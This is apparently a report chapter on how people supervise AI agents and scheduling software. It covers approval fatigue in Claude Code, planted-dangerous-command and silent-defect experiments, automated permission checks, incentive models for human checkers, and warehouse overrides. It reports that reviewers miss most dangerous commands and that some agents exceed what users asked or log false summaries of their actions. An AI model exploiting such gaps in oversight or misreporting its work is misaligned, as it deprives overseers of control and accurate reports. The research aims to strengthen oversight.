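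After an agent finishes a long task, the record of its work may be too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce two names. Asking an agent to explain its work is a poor substitute for reading the record, because the explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

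### How often users approve, interrupt or let the agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents in everyday use. It covers Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, between late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
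|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. By August, Anthropic was describing customers who left agents running overnight and reviewed the finished code in the morning.

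People were also less involved in more complex tasks. When agents that other companies had built on Claude worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks. These estimates came from a language model that sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

The later publication, from August 2026, reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, compared with the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. It says the likely cause is approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

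A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are fatigued. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. A reviewer who rejected 3% of requests at random would approve 97%, but would catch only 3% of the dangerous ones. To tell good reviewers from bad ones, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject it to ask for something different. A high rejection rate would not prove that users find the errors, because people in the plan-editing experiment who could not edit plans distrusted flawed and correct ones equally often.

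In June 2026, many users of Claude Code's command-line version had stopped seeing most permission requests. About half of active users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

### Experiments with planted errors

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which request was dangerous. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did no harm because only its text had changed.

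The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published numbers also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The software alone would have caught 937 commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, or about 5%, which would have brought the combined total to 943.

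Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, as ordinary users did, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, compared with 2.4 for the hospital staff who judged scheduling advice.

About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

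The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and no private knowledge of what the agent was supposed to do. A developer who had asked for a small change to a web page might be more surprised by a request to delete a database. Anthropic published the results to justify making the automated check the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Even so, the testers detected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and correcting for these limitations probably would not raise that to a good rate.

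A second experiment used errors that were harder to see and gave people more opportunity to investigate. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use an agent to write six short Python programs. In two of the six tasks, the agent's program contained a "silent defect", an error the built-in checks did not catch. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They could read and change the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

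One program was supposed to calculate a member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a $20 charge and a $20 refund would see a balance of $20 instead of zero.

There were usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
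|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did more checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Noticed the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

Participants noticed the defect in 32 of the 71 tasks (45%) and repaired it in 28 (39%). Most of those who missed it had done some checking, but their checks could not have revealed that error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five.

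The detection rate rose from 33% in the first three tasks to 57% in the last three. Between the two sets of tasks, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. One participant who learned that a solution had failed suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may also have helped. In the second half, participants' checks were more likely to reveal the defect and they interpreted the results better, though they did not do extra checks any more often.

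A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's previous program had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct program came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues consider this suggestive because only six people were in the second situation. Overall, people repaired about 40% of the silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

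These programs were single functions that took minutes to check. Neither experiment had people supervise an agent for hours while its plan changed, so the detection rates cover only parts of that job. In a longer task, a supervisor would also have to work out which step needs checking.

### Have experienced users grown careless?

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But they may instead have become used to good results and stopped looking closely.

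The rise in interruptions suggests that these users have not stopped paying attention altogether. They most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. But 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

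Part of the increase would occur even if people watched no more carefully, because users who have switched approvals off must interrupt the agent to stop it, when they could otherwise have refused an action. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day and may have differed from other users from the start.

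The interruption rate also says nothing about the errors that users missed. If 32% of interruptions are corrections for both groups, new users make about 1.6 corrections in 100 turns and experienced users about 2.9. Suppose the agent makes four errors in 100 turns on the new users' tasks, but ten on the experienced users' harder ones. The detection rate would then fall from 40% to 29%, even though experienced users interrupt almost twice as often. (The error rates are invented.)

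Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These data have the same problem, because the drop could reflect a better agent or less attentive users. Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate is not independent evidence that the agent improved.

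Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to whether people repaired the silent defects, but skill in Python did. Beginners repaired 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that using agents often does not by itself teach people to find an agent's errors.

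The evidence best supports a change in how people supervise agents, but nobody has measured how that change affects error detection. People who click through individual approvals catch few dangerous commands, so giving up these approvals is not necessarily careless, though it is if nothing replaces them. To measure the effect, researchers could plant harmless errors in the sessions of new and experienced users, with approvals on and off, and count how many each group catches before the agent finishes.

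### Fewer requests, at better moments

If people stop reading permission requests because there are too many, the software could ask only about the actions that matter. Anthropic's "auto mode" does this with three levels. Actions that only read files go ahead freely. Changes to files within the project also go ahead, since version control stores earlier versions and lets the user review the changes later. A second model checks the other actions, such as deleting files elsewhere or sending data to a website.

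In tests on real use inside the company, this check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person who has to approve every action and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones would stop one or two. At the rates above, the automated check would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless actions. A person reviewing only the blocked actions would have 48 to consider instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous. In practice, the agent usually looks for a safer route after a block. It goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

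Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Actions with serious consequences that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the sessions may explain some of the gap.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but points out that its automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers say the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

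A check for dangerous commands also can't replace a check of the work. An agent can calculate a group average from one fly without running a dangerous command, so auto mode's check wouldn't catch this mistake.

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the second model recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. The user knows what they meant, so it makes sense to ask them whether they authorised the action. Four participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to be able to answer such questions with an alternative, rather than only accept or reject the agent's suggestion.

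An agent can also decide when to stop and ask for clarification. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking doesn't help with errors the agent can't recognise, such as the missing certificate in the nurses' rota.

Designers still have to consider how much human work a reliable result requires, which comparing accuracy alone can miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

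### Undo, limits and records of what changed

A saved checkpoint lets a user return to an earlier state of the work so, unlike an approval, it can still help if the user notices an error late. Four participants in the aquarium study wanted to go back to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

To fix an error in an agent's work, the user has to correct it at the step where it began. If an agent calculates a wrong average at step 10 and uses it until step 40, fixing only step 40 leaves the wrong average in place. The user has to return to step 10 and redo everything that depended on it.

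Restoring the files also does not reverse effects outside them. A user can recover an old version of a report, but cannot take back an email the agent has sent or a decision a colleague has made based on a wrong figure. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions of agents built on Claude are irreversible, but if these were spread randomly, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so some users face them constantly and others hardly ever. An approval request just before an irreversible action is therefore more useful than one before a change the user can easily undo.

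Limits on an agent's permissions protect people even when nobody is watching it. Passi and Singh mention limits on which folders an agent can open, which services it can use and how much computing time it can use. If the agent that set up access to billing records had been unable to grant full control of the account, nobody would have needed to notice its mistake. But a limit can only rule out actions that are never acceptable in that task. Blocking access to the data wouldn't have worked for the agent that studied the fruit flies, because it needed the data it misused.

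For changes that stay within the limits, the user needs to know what the agent did differently. Three participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for a clearer display of how a revised plan differed from the previous one. This would spare them rereading the whole plan, but their request does not show that such a display helps people find errors. A complete list of changes could be very long, because agents often depart from their declared plans. The most useful entries would be new recipients, new data sources, skipped steps and values that the agent estimated because it could not find them.

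The summary also has to match what the agent actually did. When one participant ordered food through the agent, it logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. A summary based on that log would have repeated the error, while a picture of the cart would have revealed it.

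## Why people paid to check AI may stop looking

Clear displays and well-timed questions help only if the person supervising an AI system looks at them, and looking takes effort. If the system is nearly always right, most of that effort goes into checking plans that need no correction. In several economic models, people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. These models predict that people may check less as AI improves, even if they are neither tired nor biased.

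### When a check costs more than it saves

Suppose an error in a plan costs $500, and a check costs $10 in staff time and catches 80% of errors. (These figures are invented.) A check is worth doing when

error rate × detection rate × cost of an error > cost of the check

The two sides are equal at an error rate of 2.5%, so a sensible person checks above that rate and stops below it.

| Error rate | Saving per check | Worth $10? | Errors that get through per 1,000 plans | Cost of errors and checks |
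|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | Yes | 10 of 50 | $15,000 |
| 2% | $8 | No | 20 of 20 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $4 | No | 10 of 10 | $5,000 |

The AI with a 1% error rate makes a fifth as many errors as the one with a 5% rate, but ten errors get through in both cases. The most errors get through when the rate is 2%, because the AI is then just reliable enough that people stop checking its work.

Stopping is not careless here, since the total cost falls each time the AI improves. But stopping can raise the total cost when the person who decides whether to check bears only part of the cost of an error. Suppose a missed error costs a hospital $5,000, but the nurse in charge of the ward acts as if it cost $500. She checks the plans when the AI has a 5% error rate, and the hospital loses $60,000 per 1,000 plans, including the cost of the checks. When the error rate falls to 2%, she stops checking,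 and the loss rises to $100,000.

### Paying for correct results

An employer could try to close this gap by paying people more when the final plan is right. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the pay needed to keep a person checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

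Yin, Su and Li (2026) formalize this reasoning in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of their own. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A worker who puts in effort e bears a cost c(e) and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The employer can't observe the effort, only whether the final result is right. The worker knows the error rate and the pay rule, and chooses the effort that leaves them best off. Pay can't fall below zero, so the employer can't fine the worker.

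The final result is correct with probability 1 − p + p × q(e). If the employer pays R for each correct result, the worker increases their effort until

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much that extra effort burdens the checker. If the error rate halves, the employer has to double R to keep the checker's effort the same.

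In the example, a check raises the chance of a correct plan by four percentage points when the error rate is 5%, and by 0.8 points when it is 1%. To make $10 of effort worthwhile, the employer must pay $250 per correct plan at the 5% error rate and $1,250 at the 1% rate. Nearly every plan earns this reward, so most of the money goes to people for plans the AI got right by itself.

The high cost depends on the rule against fines. An employer who paid a fixed wage and deducted $1,250 for each missed error would deduct only $2.50 per plan on average. But few people would take a job in which one overlooked line could cost them $1,250.

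More elaborate pay rules don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that depends only on whether results are correct, and never pays less for more correct results, pay must grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero. However, their lower bound on pay grows slowly. If workers don't mind risk, it is proportional to log(1/p), where p is the error rate, so it rises by about half when the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. The fivefold increase in the example applies to a fixed reward per correct result.

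Knowledge at Wharton lists three things an employer might do instead: limit or delay the use of better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes an earlier model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues. In that model, a firm may want to leave a decision to a person, even if the AI would decide better, because having the final say motivates people to pay attention.

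### Choosing what to delegate and how hard to check

Yin and colleagues assume that the AI always produces the first version. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the worker decide that too. The worker chooses d, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and s, the effort put into checking its output. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. The probability of success is

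(1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

where p_w and p_a are the worker's and the AI's own success rates, and φ(s) is the share of AI errors that the worker finds. The three terms cover work done by hand, correct AI output, and AI errors that the worker finds and successfully corrects.

Worker and employer both gain from success and lose from failure, but the employer usually has more at stake and bears less of the effort. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with d, the amount delegated, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. In the model, the worker therefore does the task by hand, delegates it and checks, or delegates it without checking.

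This can hurt the employer, for example when the worker cannot find the AI's errors. The next table uses the values from Huang and colleagues' illustration of their model, and sets the worker's cost of doing the task by hand at 2. Working alone, the worker succeeds 75% of the time.

| AI's success rate | Worker's best choice | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Work by hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
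| 65% | Delegate without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 75% | Delegate without checking | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The worker switches when the AI's success rate passes about 61%. The switch makes almost no difference to the worker at that point, but the value to the employer drops from 6.9 to 3.8 and does not return to 6.9 until the AI succeeds about 73% of the time.

Workers who are good at finding errors delegate to the AI and check its work, and their employers gain from it. The model therefore predicts a widening gap between good and poor checkers. It also predicts a middle group who check just well enough to find delegation attractive, but not well enough for their employers to benefit.

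The switch is sudden partly because of the straight-line assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with heavier delegation, workers change their habits more gradually, although some still delegate too much.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model from records of clinicians who made diagnoses with and without AI. Working alone, one clinician got all 14 diagnoses right in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI did so in 14 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time and got all the diagnoses right in 15 cases. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The difference between 17 and 15 cases could easily be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

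### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when they have better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned them a perfect AI, a good AI, a weaker AI or no AI to help, and they knew which kind they had. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that the weaker AI was 75% accurate.

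The recruiters had an incentive to pick the best candidates, and Dell'Acqua asked them to judge on mathematical ability alone. He could score their choices objectively because he based the applications on survey data that included measured mathematical skills.

Recruiters with the better AI judged the candidates less accurately than those with the weaker AI. They spent less time on each résumé, made less effort and were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations automatically. Those with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved during the experiment, but Collins reports that those with the better AI did not.

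Dell'Acqua's model shows how better advice can lead to worse decisions. A correct decision is worth 1, and a recruiter can be certain of making one by investigating, at a cost of C. Investigating is worthwhile only if the probability that the candidate is good is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1 and the AI's advice leaves a recruiter 85% sure, they investigate and get the answer right. If a better AI leaves them 92% sure, they accept its advice and are wrong 8% of the time.

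In this model, people make perfect decisions with a useless AI, because they always investigate, and with a perfect AI, because they never need to. They make mistakes when the AI's quality is somewhere in between. Real recruiters can investigate and still be wrong, but Dell'Acqua argues that a more realistic model would keep the same trade-off between better advice and human effort.

The experiment supports the central prediction of the incentive models, because recruiters who were randomly assigned a better AI put in less effort. But saving effort doesn't explain everything the recruiters did. The effects came mainly from experienced recruiters, whose independent judgement helped them with the weaker AI and hurt them with the perfect one. Anyone who knows that an AI is perfect has nothing to gain by overruling it, so some of these recruiters were probably overconfident.

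### Managers and the "AI employee"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers the same work to review and changed only who had supposedly written it. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and analysed results from 813 who later completed the experiment and passed an attention check. The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with built-in errors. The researchers told some managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

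Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to how well they reviewed the documents. It did matter among those whose companies already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart, as 23% of the managers in the survey reported:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second review | 50% | 72% |
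| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

(The right-hand column adds the estimated effect of the label to the average for the AI tool.)

HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a trade-press report on a later version of the paper, gives the drop in error detection as about 16%. In the draft, that figure is the drop in the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%, or seven percentage points. These managers missed most of the errors even when they believed they had used a tool.

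The effect on this group needs to be replicated. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, only about 60 of them got each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but companies that put AI on their organizational charts differ from others in many ways. Wiles and colleagues found that managers' use of AI, company size and industry did not produce the same pattern, which makes those explanations less likely. These managers did not catch fewer errors when the author was called a human employee, so supervising someone else's work doesn't explain the drop.

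The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a second review if they had caught less than half of the errors, and charged them for requesting one if they had caught more. The average detection rate was 30%, so most had good reason to request one, though Wiles told HRD that those who did were "kicking it down the road". If each second reviewer independently caught the same share of errors as the first, the two together would catch about 45% of the errors in the "AI employee" group and 49% in the "AI tool" group, but the "AI employee" group would need many more second reviews.

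The label didn't change the quality of the documents or the effort needed to read them, so under the simplest incentive model it should have had no effect. The shift in responsibility could explain the result within Huang and colleagues' model, because people who feel less responsible for a failure expect to lose less from it. Wiles and colleagues did not test separately whether that shift caused the managers to miss errors.

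### Applying the results to schedules

Neither experiment involved schedules, which usually take more work to check than résumés because their entries affect one another. In the earlier example, if the nurse in charge of the ward also has to open the training register, and this raises the cost of a check from $10 to $25, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 6.25%. People may therefore stop checking schedules at error rates that would still lead a recruiter to check résumés.

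The experiments suggest that reliable software and unclear responsibility can reduce checking of schedules too, but they don't show by how much. The incentive models may also help explain why users of AI agents approve nearly every request, though the models don't include the interruptions and fatigue these users also face.

### Planted errors, audits and rewards for catches

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that money improves people's performance in traditional settings, but that its role in work with AI has been little studied. The argument for most remedies is therefore theoretical.

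An employer could reward people for catching errors instead of for correct results. In the example, the reward would still have to be $250 at an error rate of 5% and $1,250 at 1%. But the employer would pay it only when someone found an error, so the average cost would be $10 per plan in both cases. At 1%, a checker would earn one reward per 125 plans on average, and most people would want extra pay for such an uncertain income. The employer would also have to confirm each catch, or people could earn money by objecting to sound plans.

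Yin and colleagues propose planting errors on purpose. The employer makes the AI's output wrong in a random share ρ of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus b to anyone who corrects one. The worker then chooses the effort at which

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

where μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the worker. The AI's own error rate no longer appears in the formula. In the example, planting errors in 5% of plans and paying $250 for each one caught would make checking worthwhile for the worker, however reliable the AI became. The bonuses would again average $10 per plan, but they would come more often than rewards for rare real errors, and the employer would already know the right answer.

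The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If a hospital planted only double bookings, its staff would learn to look for those and might still overlook a missing certificate. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes that people have corrected. Reused mistakes are harder to recognise as planted, but there are only so many of them.

Planted errors can also do harm. If an employer planted 50 errors in 1,000 plans and the checker caught 80% of them, ten would get through, and the employer would have to withdraw all ten before anyone acted on the plans. This is easy in data labeling, the task Yin and colleagues had in mind, because the employer can discard the planted items. On a hospital ward, failing to withdraw even one planted error could injure a patient.

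Yin and colleagues tested their method on an opinion survey and a set of protein data. It cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey and about 70% less on the protein data for equally precise results. But the workers in these tests were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the savings don't show how real people would behave.

Checking can cost more than it saves, even when the incentive works perfectly. At an error rate of 1%, the employer in the example would pay $10,000 in bonuses per 1,000 plans to prevent eight real errors that would cost $4,000 in total. If each error cost $5,000, the same bonuses would prevent $40,000 of harm. Planted errors therefore make most sense where real errors are rare but very expensive, provided the employer can safely remove the planted ones.

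Random audits that check only results help less than they seem to. An employer who audits one plan in ten has to offer ten times the reward for each audited plan that proves correct, so average pay stays the same. Auditing this way saves inspection costs but does not resolve the paradox, because the audited plan would usually have been right without a check.

Auditing the checking itself avoids this problem. When Huang and colleagues add a reward for visible verification to their model, more workers check what they delegate, although the benefit depends on the workers' ability. A hospital could pay the nurse in charge for opening the training register, whether or not she finds an error. However, a log can show that she opened the register but not that she compared it with the rota.

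Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This addresses the shift in responsibility that her study found, but the study did not test the recommendation. Naming an owner also does not make errors easier to find.

It is cheaper to check only the plans that are likely to contain errors. Knowledge at Wharton advises employers to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 plans, all of them among the 100 plans that involve newly hired staff. Checking those 100 costs $1,000 and prevents eight errors that would have cost $4,000, whereas checking all 1,000 would cost $10,000 and prevent the same eight. But the employer has to know which kinds of plans are error-prone, and a software update could change that, so someone would still need to check a random sample of the other 900.

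## Software that assigns shifts and tasks, and the law on overriding it

A nurse in charge with good reason to check a rota still needs permission to change it. Shops and warehouses already use software to assign shifts and tasks, and employers decide who may override it. Researchers who study these workplaces judge overrides by results such as labour productivity or packing time, and don't plant errors in the schedules.

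### Store managers who change the staffing schedule

A supermarket's scheduling software forecasts how busy the store will be and draws up shifts to match, so a wrong forecast leads to a wrong schedule. Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo asked whether head office should let managers override such software. Their working paper from Harvard Business School, *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2024), uses five years of records from a grocery retailer with more than 500 stores.

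The study is also a chapter of Kwon's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, where Kwon describes it as examining how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool. In the laboratory, operators of unmanned vehicles did worse when they kept forcing schedule changes, but a store manager has more time to decide and knows the staff.

Another chapter of the thesis, written with Raman, studies how inconsistent schedules can make workers late or absent more often. A manager may know about this effect, which a demand forecast leaves out. Software that follows every rise and fall in demand may give a cashier an early shift on Monday and a late one on Tuesday. That matches staff to expected customers, but leaves a till empty if she doesn't come. A manager who gives her regular hours departs from the plan but may end up with more people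 at work.

Company records aren't enough to work out what share of the software's errors managers catch. Once a manager replaces a schedule, nobody can observe how the original would have worked, and the list of overrides doesn't include errors that managers missed.

The evidence on when outside knowledge helps is clearer for stock than for staff. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes managers who could override a model's advice on which parts to stock. Their overrides improved decisions about parts with volatile demand, because they anticipated changes in the chance of a sale better than the model did. But they overrode the advice on these parts only slightly more often than the advice on parts with steady demand. The odds of an override were 5.71% higher, so if they overrode 20% of the recommendations for steady parts, they overrode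 about 21% for volatile ones.

### Packers who choose a bigger box

In warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm determines which items workers should pack in each package, in what order and in which box, with the aim of filling each box as fully as possible. Packers have the items in hand and can depart from these instructions. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that they did so for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures increased packing time overall.

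The researchers distinguish two kinds of departure. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution, for example because a jacket folds up smaller than its listed size. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't follow the instructions exactly or prefers not to. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) lists orders with many items or unusual shapes as examples.

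Only an information deviation clearly shows that the worker has found a better plan. But a complexity deviation can also reveal a fault in the software's plan, because a plan that works for the box but doesn't suit the packer's abilities is a poor one for that warehouse.

Some overrides can be useful even when overrides lose time on average. Suppose packers depart from the instructions for 58 of 1,000 packages, saving 20 seconds each on 18 and losing 30 seconds each on 40. (The split and the times are invented.) The net loss is 840 seconds. Banning all departures would give up the 360 seconds saved and might not recover the 1,200 lost, because a packer who can't fit the items into the box would still have to spend time solving the problem.

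Sun and colleagues changed the instructions instead. Their new algorithm used past behaviour to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and prescribed a larger box from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller reports that the time saved was worth more than the extra cardboard and that the method could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

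The experiment shows that an employer can use overrides to find where its software goes wrong. But software that learns from overrides can also learn workers' mistakes. If packers took large boxes merely out of habit, software that predicted their choices would instruct them to keep doing so. The experiment guarded against this by measuring packing time separately. Packers could override both algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show what a ban on overrides would have done.

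### Amazon's case for enforcing the software's decisions

Amazon's internal plans go in the opposite direction, according to documents and messages that Business Insider obtained in 2026. The company is testing software that recommends where warehouse staff should work. Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket* reports that one system, Full Facility Load Balancing, uses package volumes and forecasts to recommend moving staff between areas, and updates its calculations about every three minutes. A manager who examined all of the roughly 160 updates in an eight-hour shift would have little time for other work.

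Some managers asked engineers to switch the system off. El HuffPost's *'Apágalo ahora y te lo explico'* reports their complaints that the software recommended removing staff after a brief dip in packages, although the work could pick up again minutes later. They also complained that it moved people out of critical areas and left others idle while systems synchronised. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man was much better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67.

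All these managers believed they knew something the software did not. The last example also shows how an override can introduce an error. Age and size are poor guides to how well somebody does the job, and assigning work by age or size could be discrimination.

Some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect productivity there, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation. Amazon's documents mention overstaffing and managers who edited time records to conceal working hours. An override, like a pilot's rejection of a proposed route, therefore doesn't always mean that someone has caught an error.

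Amazon argued in one document that good recommendations are not enough, because manual changes and old habits weaken even the best model. In another, it argued that it can't measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing the algorithm's decisions. A planning document set enforcement as the goal for 2026. An Amazon spokesperson told Business Insider that the premise of its report was incorrect. Amazon says it is testing the software in a small number of US warehouses, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the complaints were neither widespread nor persistent.

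The argument about measurement has some merit. If a manager changes half the recommendations and the shift goes badly, nobody can tell whether the software or the changes were to blame. But enforcing every recommendation would leave nothing to compare the results with. Amazon could follow the software on randomly chosen shifts, allow overrides on the rest, and compare delays, idle time and injuries. Recording managers' reasons for each override would also show which facts the software lacks. Neither the complaints nor Amazon's estimate that it could save $193 million a year is enough to show how often the software's recommendations are wrong.

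### The worker who notices first

Tomas is the one person certain to know that he has no certificate for chemotherapy. He can find the error in the nurses' rota by reading his own line, without access to the training register. But the nurse in charge has the authority to change the rota, so Tomas has to persuade her.

Workers often see the effects of a schedule before their managers do. A courier finds the closed road, and a cashier knows that she can't work on Tuesday evening. The Alibaba packers were unusual because the same person could notice a problem and correct it. When the two roles are separate, an error has to pass through several hands:

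share of errors corrected = share that workers notice × share of those they report × share of reports that a manager acts on in time

In a hypothetical workplace, workers notice 80% of the errors in their own assignments and report half of those, and managers act in time on half of the reports. This means 20% of the errors are corrected. Training workers to notice every error would raise this to 25%, while getting them to report every error they already notice would raise it to 40%.

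Workers may have good reasons to keep quiet. *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) cites Human Rights Watch's interviews with platform workers in the United States and a dozen other countries. Some said that bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work. They knew the work was dangerous but had a financial reason to accept it.

A worker also sees only part of the schedule. Ruth would notice that she has two tasks at nine o'clock, but a courier sent across town can't see that another courier was free nearby. Only someone who can see all the assignments, or couriers who compare theirs, could find that mistake.

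### The Platform Work Directive

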